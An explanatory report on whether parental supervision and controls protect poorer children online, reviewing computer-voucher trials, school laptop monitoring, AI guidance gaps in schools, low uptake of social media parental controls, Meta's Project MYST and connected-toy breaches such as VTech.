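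The Institute for Family Studies found in *High Tech, Low Play* that US parents of higher socio-economic status tend to put more restrictions on their children's use of screens in general. One reason may be that restrictions take more away from some children than from others. *Digital Well-Being and Superdigital Citizenship* (2025), an interview study of 25 middle-class and low-income parents during the pandemic, describes middle-class parents who wanted a healthy balance between screen time and schoolwork. The low-income parents were more concerned with their children's access to varied resources for learning and social contact, online and in person. McClain, Sidoti and colleagues similarly found that lower-income parents were more likely than others to let a young child use a smartphone to learn or to avoid feeling left out. If a chatbot is the only tutor a family can afford, banning it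 takes more away from the child than it would from one who has other help.

Poorer parents do seem to care about supervision. In the same Pew survey, 82% of lower-income parents called managing screen time a priority, compared with 90% of upper-income parents, and similar shares of both groups called it one of their biggest priorities. Lower-income parents were more likely than middle-income ones to say they were doing the best they could (63% against 54%). Two-thirds of all parents surveyed wanted technology companies to do more to set rules. Internet Matters (2026), a British online safety organisation, told the UK government that parents accept their own role but can't keep children safe alone.

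### What a question about income misses

Income is a poor guide to how much some parents can supervise, and single parents are the clearest example. Livingstone and Zhang found that single parents reported more mediation than couples did, even though they have one adult's time where other homes may have two. They also reported more online harm to their children. Parents of children with special educational needs reported more of both too, despite facing more barriers to using the internet themselves. Livingstone and Zhang suspect that families under pressure find ways to compensate. That is encouraging, but the survey measured what parents did, not how hard it was for them. It also had no category for parents' own disabilities, which could make a settings menu hard to read or use.

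Working hours are harder to find in the data. Zhao and colleagues recorded employment status, which puts a parent who is home by six in the same category as one who works nights. In Pew's focus groups, one parent with a full-time job and three other children at home described turning on the television first thing "to just keep some of my sanity." Parents like that may be missing from the surveys altogether. Only about 1% of the people Pew's survey firm originally approached both joined its panel and answered the chatbot survey. For Common Sense Media's survey, the figure was about 4%. Survey firms correct for many differences between the people who answer and those who don't. Common Sense Media's firm adjusted for education, home ownership and civic engagement, but not for how much free time a parent has.

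Both AI surveys also missed some families because of language. They ran only in English and Spanish, so a parent who reads only Vietnamese or Arabic could not have taken part. In Common Sense Media's survey, 50 of the 1,204 children answered in Spanish. The surveys probably understate how much language matters because they leave out the families for whom it matters most.

Children who live with someone other than a parent are the hardest to find in the surveys. McClain, Anderson and colleagues describe their results as representing teenagers who live with their parents, which leaves out those in children's homes or foster care. Common Sense Media reached children through a parent or legal guardian, so a grandmother who has raised a boy for years without becoming his legal guardian would not have qualified. For children in state care, it can be unclear who the supervising adult is. The foster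 carer sees the child every day, a social worker may have to approve decisions, and either of them may change within the year.

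## What happened when home computers and school technology reached poorer families?

Governments were giving computers to poorer children long before chatbots, usually with little help for the parents who would have to supervise their use. The best-known study, from Romania, found that children's grades fell. Later trials elsewhere mostly found no effect on schoolwork. School technology has caused different problems because parents often had no way to supervise it.

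### Romania's computer vouchers

In 2004 Romania began giving low-income families vouchers worth €200 (about $300) towards a home computer. To apply in 2008, a family needed a child in education and a monthly income below 150 lei per person, around $65. The government ranked the 52,212 families that qualified, starting with the poorest, and had money for 35,484 vouchers. The income cut-off for receiving one was 62.58 lei per person, or about $27.

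Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, used that cut-off to estimate the computers' effects. A family with an income of 62 lei a head is hardly different from one with 63, but the first got a voucher and the second didn't. If their children's grades then diverge, the voucher is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if families had understated their incomes to qualify, but they had little reason to do so because nobody knew the cut-off beforehand and almost every applicant in the previous two years had received a voucher.

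In spring 2009, interviewers visited 3,354 of the families. A voucher had raised the chance of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points and children's computer use by about three hours a week. Grades in maths, English and Romanian were lower by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on Romania's ten-point scale. The children did better on a test of computer skills, also by about a third of a standard deviation. They also scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning, but that gain shrank when the researchers compared only families very close to the cut-off.

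The children mostly played games. Of households with a computer, 87% had games installed. The education ministry had also offered voucher winners 530 free multimedia lessons, but someone had to install them, and only 9% of households had any educational software. Optional benefits can evidently go unused, just as optional safeguards can. Children with vouchers were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day, and they were less likely to read for pleasure. They may also have done less homework, though the evidence for that is weaker.

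A computer with a few games on it was enough to lower grades. Only 14% of the households had internet access, and the vouchers didn't change that, so strangers and adult websites can't explain much of the fall.

An ordinary survey would have suggested instead that home computers raise grades. Among the families that did not get a voucher, 37% had a computer anyway, and their children had higher grades than the children without one. Parents who buy a computer on a very low income probably differ from their neighbours in other ways that help a child at school. Any survey that compares families who have turned on parental controls with families who haven't has the same problem.

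### Did parental rules help?

About a third of the Romanian children had parents who set rules about computer use, and about a third had parents who set rules about homework. Some had both. Malamud and Pop-Eleches checked whether the vouchers had different effects in these homes.

Homework rules seemed to offset about half of the fall in grades, and the children still gained as much in computer skills. Children with rules about the computer itself used it less and learned less about it, but their grades fell just as much.

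If this is right, the more useful rule was the one that needed no technical knowledge. A mother who has never used a computer can insist that the maths gets done first. She still needs to be at home in the evening, or to have a child who follows the rule when she isn't.

The finding is only suggestive, as Malamud and Pop-Eleches acknowledge, because parents chose their own rules. Parents who are strict about homework may also help with it. The interviewers also asked about rules after the computers had arrived, so some parents may have restricted the computer because their child's grades were already slipping. This would make the restriction seem ineffective even if it worked.

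The study also can't show whether richer parents would have coped better, because it only compares poor children with and without a voucher. It is good evidence that a new device can harm schoolwork in poor homes, but much weaker evidence that a lack of supervision was the reason.

A trial with about 7,700 parents in Chile tested supervision more directly. In *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2017) sent parents weekly text messages with randomly assigned content. Some parents received specific information about how much their child was using the internet, which cut the children's use by 6–10%. Others received encouragement and help to install parental-control software, which had no significant effect.

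The software may still have been useful once installed, since an offer of help may not lead to a working control. The Chilean results do suggest that many parents will act on a plain message sent to them. But the study measured time online, and a child can spend 10% less time online without being any safer. Malamud (2019) later argued that parents have an important role in monitoring technology use because children don't always choose the activities that build their skills. The Chilean results suggest that information may help parents more with that role than another piece of software to set up.

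### Did computers widen the gap between rich and poor?

The Romanian study couldn't answer this question, but *Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez, 2014) examined it directly in North Carolina. It used school records, which included pupils' answers about home computers, to follow the same children from about age 10 to 14 and compare their test scores before and after they got a computer at home. It also compared areas that got high-speed internet at different times.

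Children's maths and reading scores fell modestly after they got a computer at home, and stayed lower. The drop was far smaller than in Romania. Vigdor and colleagues concluded that giving every pupil a home computer and fast internet would widen the gaps in test scores between richer and poorer children, which such programmes are meant to narrow.

They suggested that parents in disadvantaged homes might do less to monitor children's computer use or steer them towards schoolwork. This is an inference, because school records can show that a girl's reading score dropped after she got a computer, but not whether anyone supervised her. The computers also weren't assigned at random. A family may buy one in the same year that a parent starts a job with longer hours, and the job could also affect the scores.

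### The trials that found no effect

Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, avoided that problem with a randomised trial. They recruited 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home, mostly aged 12 to 14, from 15 schools in California's Central Valley. On average, 81% of pupils at these schools qualified for free or cheaper lunches, and 43% of the children in the trial came from homes where English was the main language. Half of the children in the trial, chosen at random, got a refurbished computer in the autumn. The other half got theirs at the end of the school year, after the researchers had collected the results. Nobody gave the families any training.

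The computers made no detectable difference to grades, test scores, attendance or behaviour at school. The trial was large enough for Fairlie and Robinson to rule out a fall in average grades of more than about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. Relative to the spread of grades, a fall as large as the one in Romania would have been about 0.45 points.

| | Romania | California |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computer use per week | About 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
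| Home internet | 14% of households, unchanged by the voucher | 42% with a free computer, 17% without |
| Use for schoolwork | No clear increase | 0.8 hours more per week |
| Time on homework | Possibly less | No change |
| Computer skills | Better | No change |
| Grades | Lower by about a third of a standard deviation | No change |

*Sources: Malamud and Pop-Eleches; Fairlie and Robinson.*

The Californian children also gained 0.8 hours a week of games and 0.6 hours of social networking, but they did some schoolwork on the computer too, and the effects may have cancelled each other out. Fairlie and Robinson offer two further explanations. A home computer was less of a novelty for poor children in the United States, where most of their classmates already had one. American schools also used computers much more, so a child could get more educational use out of one at home.

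Another possibility is that the Californian children had less homework time to lose, since those without a computer spent only 2.6 hours a week on homework. The Californian results also cover only about six months of use, while the Romanian families had owned their computers for most of a year. None of these explanations has been properly tested, and several could be true at once.

Fairlie and Robinson also looked at supervision. Before anyone received a computer, they asked the children whether they had a curfew and whether their parents limited their television. Asking beforehand avoids one of the weaknesses of the Romanian study. The free computer added nearly three hours a week of games and social networking for children without a curfew, and a little over one hour for children with a curfew. But its effect on grades was no better for the children with curfews. Television rules made no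 clear difference to either outcome.

A curfew is a crude measure of supervision, and about four in five of the children had one, so the group without a curfew was small. Even so, parental rules changed what children did on the computer without changing the outcome the adults cared about. Surveying which families have rules about AI may likewise be a poor way to learn which children come to harm.

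The computers also gave some parents a new way to supervise. Parents in homes with a free computer were more likely to check their child's grades, assignments and attendance online.

Trials in Peru found much the same. In *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues gave about 1,000 laptops to primary school children in Lima, chosen by lottery. The children became good at using that laptop, which had unusual software, but no better at using a Windows computer. Their school results didn't change, but they read fewer books and their teachers thought they made less effort in class. In *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (2019), Malamud, Cueto and colleagues tested laptops with free high-speed internet. The children got better at using the internet, but their maths, reading and grades stayed the same.

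An earlier Peruvian programme gave schools laptops that children were supposed to be able to take home, but only 40% did so. Fairlie and Robinson explain that some head teachers and parents kept the laptops at school because they feared nobody would replace one that got broken or stolen. Families that can't afford to replace a device may supervise it by keeping it out of the home.

*Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* links free laptops in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to better maths skills. It also notes that a poor household might sell the laptop, and the child would then benefit little.

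The randomised trials are more reassuring than the Romanian study. Computers in poorer homes don't always harm schoolwork, even when nobody trains the parents. But the trials mainly measured grades and skills, and a child's grades don't necessarily fall when a stranger messages her or a company collects her data.

### Tracking that parents couldn't see

When schools closed in 2020, governments told hundreds of millions of children to learn online and recommended products for doing so. Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 of these products, endorsed by 49 governments, in *"How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?"* (2022). It found that 89% handled data in ways that endangered or violated children's rights. Many could track children across the internet or over time, and many sent data to advertising companies, mostly without the child's or parents' knowledge.

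Even a careful parent could do almost nothing about the tracking in school technology. It was invisible in normal use, and Human Rights Watch needed technical tests to detect it. Parents who found out often had no alternative, because refusing the product meant their child missed lessons. A parent who worked as a software engineer was in nearly the same position as one who worked as a cleaner, although the engineer might have known how to block a tracker.

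Human Rights Watch showed that the risk of tracking was widespread, but didn't measure whether poorer children were tracked more. They may have been, since families with money could pay for a tutor or a different product. They could also have been tracked less, because many of the poorest children had no device or connection and so missed the tracking along with the lessons.

### When the school does the supervising

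Many American schools lend pupils laptops with monitoring software. Depending on the product, staff can see a pupil's screen, block websites or receive an alert when the software finds words that suggest self-harm or violence. The monitoring often continues in the evening, when pupils use the laptops at home.

School monitoring of students' searches could help families with little capacity to supervise. If a boy searches for ways to hurt himself while his father is on a night shift, a school counsellor may find out when nobody at home would have. The father doesn't have to link an account or read a help page.

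The school decides what counts as a warning sign and who hears about it. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, reported that 89% of teachers said their school used monitoring software. Of the teachers at those schools, 44% knew of at least one pupil whom the police had contacted because of something the software flagged. These figures come from teachers' reports, so they don't show how many pupils the police contacted or how many of the alerts were justified.

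Poorer pupils are probably monitored more, because they are more likely to depend on the school's laptop. In 2021, staff in wealthier school districts told the Center that their pupils were more likely to have their own devices, which the software usually doesn't cover. This is a sensible inference from the interviews, but they didn't measure how often the software flags poor and rich pupils or what happens to them afterwards.

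Depending on school devices may also protect poorer pupils from some AI products. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,017 US teenagers. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on their school's network or laptop. Of those who met a block, 59% used a personal device instead. A teenager whose only device is a school laptop can't do that as easily.

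Common Sense Media doesn't break these figures down by income, however, and students can get round a school's block with a phone. Lower-income parents are more likely than richer ones to give a young child a smartphone, so poorer teenagers whose only laptop is the school's may still have a phone. It's therefore unclear which families' children the blocks stop. But the blocks do show the limits of school supervision, since they cover only the school's equipment and a child can use the same chatbot on another device.

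### The PowerSchool breach

Parents have even less control over the records a school keeps. Thousands of North American schools use PowerSchool's software to store pupils' names, addresses, grades and sometimes medical details or Social Security numbers. In December 2024 the company discovered that someone had used a stolen login to copy this data. US prosecutors later charged a 19-year-old college student, who pleaded guilty. The prosecutors said the records belonged to more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

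PowerSchool paid a ransom in the hope that the data would be deleted, but in May 2025 school districts received new threats from someone who had some of it.

The data was stolen because PowerSchool's own security failed, and no parental control could have prevented it. But the remedy depended on parents. PowerSchool offered two years of free identity protection, but families had to sign up for it. Parents could also ask the credit agencies to freeze a child's file so that nobody could borrow money in the child's name, which meant finding out that this was possible, collecting documents and contacting each agency separately.

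A breach unrelated to supervision at home could still leave some children better protected than others. Families with fewer resources seem likely to have taken up the offer less often, for the same reasons they might miss other opt-in protections. But there are no public figures on sign-ups by income, or on how many children in richer and poorer families later had their identities misused.

### Do poorer schools get less help with AI?

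Researchers have directly measured a gap in AI guidance between poorer and better-off schools. RAND, a US research institute, asked school principals about the 2023–24 school year for *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (2025). Only 18% said their school or district had given staff or pupils any guidance on using AI. The figure was 13% in the poorest schools and 25% in the least poor.

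There was a similar gap in teacher training. According to RAND's *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. About 48% of all districts had provided some training, up from 23% a year before, so the figures for both groups are probably higher by now. If districts kept to their plans, nearly all the low-poverty ones would have trained teachers by autumn 2025, but only about six in ten of the high-poverty ones.

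These figures count whether a district held any training, which could mean a term of workshops or a single afternoon session run by a salesman. They also don't show that pupils in districts without training came to more harm, because a teacher may give good advice without training, or have had plenty and never mention the subject in class.

Many pupils hear little from their schools about using AI. In the Common Sense Media survey from spring 2026, 70% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, but 35% didn't know or didn't understand their school's rules on it. Another 9% thought the school had none. Only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI, and 30% had discussed how to use it safely. The survey ran only in English and has no results by income or school poverty, so it can't show whether pupils in poorer schools were more confused than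 others.

Parents seem to give more safety talks than teachers do. In Common Sense Media's earlier survey, the share of teenagers who reported a safety talk at home was nearly twice the share who reported one from a teacher, and children in the lowest income group reported talks at home most often. If that result is right, many poorer parents, many of whom have never been taught the subject themselves, are already making up for schools that have had less training than richer ones.

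## Did parental controls on social media reach the children most at risk?

Social media companies offered parents free controls before AI companies did, so there is a longer record of what families did with them. Most families never turned them on. Discord and Snapchat have given exact figures, and so few minors on them had a linked parent that the controls can't have protected many children, rich or poor. It is much harder to tell whether the controls helped the few children who had them.

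### How many families used the controls?

In March 2024, Discord and Snapchat told the US Senate Judiciary Committee how many parents used their parental controls (Tenbarge, 2024, *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*). Discord, a chat platform popular with teenagers, had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone. Worldwide, 15,500 children's accounts had a linked parent, so the share was at most 0.6%. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18, and 400,000 of them, or 0.7%, had a linked parent. Discord's tool was less than a year old, which may partly explain its low figure. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, gave the senators no detailed data.

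Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, according to people who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post for *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*. The Post also reported that child-safety experts inside Meta had long warned against relying on features that so few people used. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that Meta's own data showed people overwhelmingly didn't use the parental supervision tools in virtual reality either.

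Newer figures are scarce. In August 2026 a group of US states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. The trial produced figures for two tools that teenagers operate themselves. Take a Break reminds them to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode silences notifications at night.

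| Control | Who turns it on | When | Share using it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord Family Center | Parent | Early 2024 | At most 0.6% of minors | Tenbarge |
| Snapchat Family Center | Parent | Early 2024 | 0.7% of minors | Tenbarge |
| Instagram supervision | Parent | End of 2022 | Under 10% of teenagers | The Washington Post |
| Instagram Take a Break | Teenager | Before late 2024 | 1.8% | SBS |
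| Instagram Quiet Mode | Teenager | Before late 2024 | 8.7% | SBS |
| Screen-time controls on a smartphone | Parent | 2025 | 47% of parents | California committee |
| Controls on a desktop computer | Parent | 2025 | 46% of parents | California committee |
| Controls on a games console | Parent | 2025 | 35% of parents | California committee |

Parents had no way to know that about 1.8% of teenagers had turned on Instagram's reminders. In a 2021 blog post, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be true because the 90% counts only teenagers who had already turned the reminders on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports his answer that the low uptake became "entirely moot" in late 2024, when Meta turned the reminders on by default for all teenagers. The states'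 lawyer pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

Meta was partly responsible for the low uptake. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app and that Meta's leaders didn't approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He added that turning on such features by default would have noticeably reduced how much people used Instagram.

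The device figures in the table come from a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a US nonprofit, which the California committee cites. They are far higher than the platforms' figures, partly because a time limit on a phone can cover every app at once, while a parent who relies on the platforms' own tools has to link accounts on each one.

But the survey also counts parents' answers, whereas Discord and Snapchat counted accounts, and parents may define parental controls broadly. Mostafavi's *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps* describes an older US poll in which only one in six parents of young social media users said they used no parental controls. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than 1% of accounts having a linked parent, unless most of those parents meant something else, such as the settings on the family tablet.

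### Why parents didn't use them

Ipsos (2023) asked parents who didn't use parental controls why not. Most (60%) said they trusted their children to make good decisions, while 29% didn't know about the tools and 13% thought they were ineffective.

The parents who didn't know about the tools failed at an early step in the process described in the Oakfield and Riverside example. Others chose not to begin because they trusted their children, and a better help page wouldn't persuade parents who see no need for the controls. Some of them were probably right, but others may have known less than they thought. In a 2023 Microsoft survey, 74% of teenagers said they had met a risk online in the past year, while only 62% of parents believed their child had.

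Time also matters. In the poll that Mostafavi describes, two in five parents said that monitoring their child's apps took too much of it.

### Could richer families have had most of the controls?

The California committee states that differences in economic, social and cultural capital affect how many families adopt controls, and cites a survey by Zhao and colleagues. The survey only weakly supports this, because it covered parents' general methods of supervision and doesn't show who had linked an account on Snapchat. The committee also doesn't break down the device figures by income.

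Even if all 400,000 of Snapchat's linked teenagers had come from the richest fifth of families, only about 3% of the teenagers in that fifth would have had a linked parent. Parental controls on Snapchat therefore can't have created a large gap in protection between rich and poor, because almost nobody used them.

Instagram's overall figure puts a much looser limit on how uneven use could have been between richer and poorer teenagers. If just under 10% of teenagers had supervision on and all of them came from the richest fifth, nearly half of that fifth would have had it. Nobody has shown that use was anywhere near this uneven, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

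Families use device controls the most, and use of these controls could also differ the most by income. An average of 47% could mean 47% in every income group, or 70% in the richer half of families and 24% in the poorer half. A breakdown by income would therefore be most useful for device controls.

No one knows how many at-risk teenagers had linked accounts, either. The counts that Discord and Snapchat gave the Senate don't separate teenagers in trouble from those doing well. Some parents probably linked accounts because something had already gone wrong. But a boy who goes online to get away from arguments with his mother is unlikely to help her link an account to his.

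Parental controls didn't reach many younger children at all. The committee cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 children aged 11 to 15, in which 64% of those under 13 used social media, although the main platforms don't allow users that young. Most had presumably given a false age.

### Do controls work when families use them?

In a 2023 review, Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone looked for evidence that parental controls do what families want. As quoted by the California committee, they found no study that matched parents' reasons for using a control with the outcome the study measured. They found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after the family began using controls, and it reported no effect. Most of the research relied on whether parents felt satisfied or thought things had improved, and even those results were a mix of good, neutral and bad.

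Suppose a mother who is worried about strangers messaging her daughter installs a filter, then tells a researcher she feels reassured. Her answer may be honest, but her daughter could be getting as many messages from strangers as before. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the daughter about the messages before and after the filter was installed, and compare her answers with those of girls whose families didn't install it.

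There are reasons to expect parental controls to fall short. The committee cites Pew research in which parents worried most about online predators, explicit content and bullying, while the most common tools offered little beyond time limits and website blocking. A predator can also start a conversation in a game, continue it on Discord and move it to Instagram, and each platform's parental tool covers only the part that happens there.

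Children also get round controls. According to the committee, a 2024 Ofcom report found that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision, and 68% knew of ways to do it. Evasion is probably easiest when the child understands the device better than the parent does. Livingstone and Zhang's results suggest this is more common when parents have less education.

Paying for a better product doesn't always help. Apple doesn't let outside monitoring apps see what an iPhone does over the mobile network, so a child can suspend the monitoring by turning off the wifi. These apps also need periodic backups to a separate device to scan WhatsApp messages. A richer family can afford both the subscription and the device, but may gain only a small advantage.

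The committee also reports that monitoring tools may cause family conflict and damage trust. It reports that 76% of children's app-store reviews of parental control apps gave them one star, and that some described the apps as "stalking". Children who like an app their parents installed probably don't review it, so the figure probably overstates how many object. A gay teenager who relies on an online support group his parents don't know about has a better reason than most to object.

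Some of the platforms' safety features fail through no fault of the parent. *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian report, describes an independent test of 86 features meant to protect young people on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Researchers couldn't get nine to work, judged that 34 gave too little protection, and found eight so deep in the settings that a child couldn't realistically reach them. Features against bullying and compulsive use did worst. The platforms dispute several of the findings. The researchers didn't test the supervision tools on parents' accounts, so the results are better evidence of how well the features protect a child without a parent's help than of how much protection a parent with a linked account adds.

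### What Meta's Project MYST found

Meta and the University of Chicago studied parental supervision in Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Mosseri confirmed that Meta hadn't published the findings or issued warnings to parents or teenagers based on them.

They came out in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley, blamed Instagram and Google's YouTube for years of mental health struggles. Both companies denied the claim. She had also sued Snap and ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, but they settled before the trial.

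Her lawyer quoted the study's finding that parental and household factors had "little association with teens' reported levels of attentiveness to their social media use," according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids*. "Attentiveness" seems to mean roughly how well teenagers felt they kept their use in check. The study also found that teenagers who had been through stressful events, such as bullying or family trouble, were less attentive.

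The American Bazaar also quotes the researchers as finding "no association" between supervision and attentiveness, whether they used the parents' reports of supervision or the teenagers'. Because the two separate measures gave the same result, one side's faulty memory is a less likely explanation. ProPakistani wrongly presents this as parents and teenagers agreeing that supervision makes no difference, which would be an opinion and so less informative.

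Kaley's lawyer cited the study to argue that responsibility shouldn't rest on parents alone. Kaley's mother had tried to limit her use of social media and had sometimes taken her phone away. Mosseri testified that he knew the project only by name, although documents suggested that he had approved it.

Meta's lawyers replied that the survey measured whether teenagers felt they were using social media too much, not whether they were clinically addicted. That is a fair objection to some of the coverage, such as TechCrunch's *Meta’s own research found parental supervision doesn’t really help* (2026), which refers to "compulsive" use, a stronger word than "attentiveness". But the objection isn't evidence that Meta's parental controls work. A jury couldn't settle whether they work either, because it had to decide what happened to one young woman, and her experience can't show what the controls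 do for other families.

### Why the survey can't show that controls have no effect

The parents in Project MYST chose how closely to supervise their children, as the Romanian parents did with their computer rules. If worried parents supervise more, a control that helps can appear to have no effect.

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 teenagers are struggling. Without supervision, 60% of the struggling teenagers and 20% of the others would overuse social media. Supervision halves the risk for both groups, but most parents of struggling teenagers supervise them, while most other parents don't.

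| | Supervised | Not supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling teenagers | 350 | 50 |
| Of these, overusing social media | 105 (30%) | 30 (60%) |
| Other teenagers | 150 | 450 |
| Of these, overusing social media | 15 (10%) | 90 (20%) |
| All who overuse social media | 120 of 500 (24%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

A survey would find overuse at 24% in both groups, and so no association with supervision, even though supervision halved overuse among the teenagers who had it. The example assumes that parents differ a lot in how they respond to trouble, so a real survey might not miss an effect this large, but it could more easily miss a smaller one.

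The bias can also go in the opposite direction if calm, well-organised families supervise most. A control that has no effect will then look helpful, and one that shows no association might be doing harm. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but a parent's hunch that something is wrong is hard to measure.

Project MYST also probably surveyed few families who used the apps' own controls. Of 1,000 families, about seven would have a linked parent at Snapchat's rate of linked accounts, and fewer than 100 would have supervision on at Instagram's rate at the end of 2022. Unless the families in the survey used these tools far more than others did, their answers about supervision mostly concern rules and watching at home, so the survey can't show much about what would happen if more families used the apps' controls.

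The measures were also imprecise, because parents and teenagers don't always report supervision accurately, and teenagers may misjudge their own attentiveness. Random errors like these usually make a real association look weaker than it is. The quoted findings don't cover whether controls block messages from strangers, which a control might do even if it doesn't improve a teenager's self-discipline.

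Still, the study is some evidence against the more optimistic claims. If supervision greatly improved teenagers' control over their own use, and worried parents weren't much more likely to supervise, the study should have found an association. The result also fits the trial in Chile, where help with installing parental-control software had no significant effect on internet use. That trial assigned the help at random, so its result can't be due to worried parents supervising more.

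### Were poorer or more troubled children harmed more?

Project MYST suggests that teenagers under stress find it harder to manage their use of social media. It is unclear which causes the other. A girl may scroll more after being bullied, or she may be bullied more because she spends longer online. Mosseri acknowledged that some people might use Instagram to escape difficult circumstances. Either way, a teenager in trouble seems to need more help than parental controls give.

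Stress isn't the same as poverty, though, since bullying and divorce also affect children in rich families. The study found little association between some household factors and attentiveness, but the quoted passage doesn't list those factors, so we can't use it as evidence about income.

The psychologist Candice Odgers made the best-known argument that the harm is unequal. She wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that smartphones are bad for some teenagers rather than all of them, and that those who already struggle offline may suffer more online. She cited survey answers in which teenagers from low-income families more often reported that trouble on social media had led to fights or problems at school. These reports come closer to measuring harm than hours online would. But a quarrel on Instagram may be more likely to end in a fight at a school where fights are already common, so the gap in harm may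 begin outside the app.

Later research hasn't confirmed that social media harms teenagers' mental health on average. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,600 British pupils, aged roughly 12 to 15, from 2021 to 2023. They found that when pupils used social media more than they usually did, it didn't lead to more worry, sadness or loneliness a year later, for girls or boys. Almost 30% of the pupils qualified for free school meals, which in Britain go to children from low-income families, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

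That result is reassuring about the average pupil but much less so about the poorest. If extra time online harmed only pupils on free school meals, averaging over all pupils would shrink the effect to less than a third of its real size and make it easier to miss. The researchers also surveyed pupils only once a year, so they could have missed problems that arose in spring and passed by autumn. They measured hours online, which don't show whether a girl was chatting with her cousin or reading about extreme diets.

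Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media is harming young people on a large scale, think the averages miss most of the damage. As Platformer describes their argument, effects that look small across the population can be much larger for girls with body-image problems, boys blackmailed with sexual pictures, and children who are bullied or already have mental health problems. This supports Odgers's view that harm falls on some teenagers more than others, but it doesn't show that those harmed most are poor.

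If anything, higher-income parents were more likely to report problems. Pew Research Center found that about half of parents with household incomes of $75,000 or more thought their teenager spent too much time on TikTok, compared with 36% of those with lower incomes. The pattern was similar for Snapchat, but there was no significant difference for Instagram. Livingstone and Zhang found a difference in the same direction for online harm in Britain.

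These answers don't show that richer children suffer more. A parent with a strict idea of how much TikTok is too much will complain sooner. Parents also miss things, as the Microsoft survey showed. If poorer parents miss more because they are at work in the evenings, their reports will make their children look safer than they are.

Some evidence from schools suggests that children who are already behind have more to gain than their classmates from a restriction that doesn't depend on a parent finding a setting. Platformer cites several studies in which getting smartphones out of schools improved academic performance, particularly among lower-achieving pupils. Those pupils aren't necessarily poor, and better marks don't prove that the phones were harming them in other ways.

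## Do cheap connected devices and AI toys shift more risk onto poorer buyers?

Parents can decide whether to turn on a social media control, but a connected device, such as a talking doll or a TV box that goes online, is often already unsafe when the family opens it. Cheap phones and TV boxes seem more likely to arrive with malware, and one US carrier sold an infected phone specifically to people on low incomes. Connected toys fit this pattern less well, because some of those with the worst failures weren't cheap.

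### How a low price can become a risk

A connected device needs security updates for as long as anyone uses it. Suppose a hypothetical $400 phone gets updates for seven years and a $100 phone gets them for two. Staying protected for seven years takes four of the cheaper phones, which also cost $400. A family that can't spend $400 at once may buy the $100 phone and keep it for five years, the last three without updates.

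A maker that earns little on each device may also seek other income, such as payment for installing another company's app. After the infected phone case, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warned that cheaper phones with "a secondary payment in personal data" could become a business model.

Buyers can't easily protect themselves by choosing safer products. A parent can check whether a teddy bear's eyes are loose, but not where it sends a child's voice. If a safe TV box and an infected one look the same in the shop, few people will pay more for the safe one, so its maker has little reason to spend money on security. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang term for bad used cars. A high price doesn't guarantee safety either, since makers of expensive toys can neglect security.

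### Breaches that parents couldn't have stopped

VTech makes learning tablets and other electronic toys. In November 2015 an intruder got into its customer database, which held children's names and birthdates and their parents' postal addresses. The company's messaging service also stored photos and voice messages. VTech (2016) says it learned of the intrusion nine days later, when a journalist emailed to ask about it.

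The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused VTech of failing to take reasonable security measures, such as using a system to detect intruders. It also alleged that VTech's privacy policy promised to encrypt most personal information, when the company had encrypted none of it. VTech settled for $650,000 (FTC, 2018), or about 22 cents for each American child with a profile.

A parent who read the privacy policy would have been falsely reassured. A cautious parent who bought the toy could do no more than give a false name and birthday. Parents also had to do some of the repair work. When the service reopened, they had to choose a new password and consent again, and VTech advised them to change any matching passwords elsewhere.

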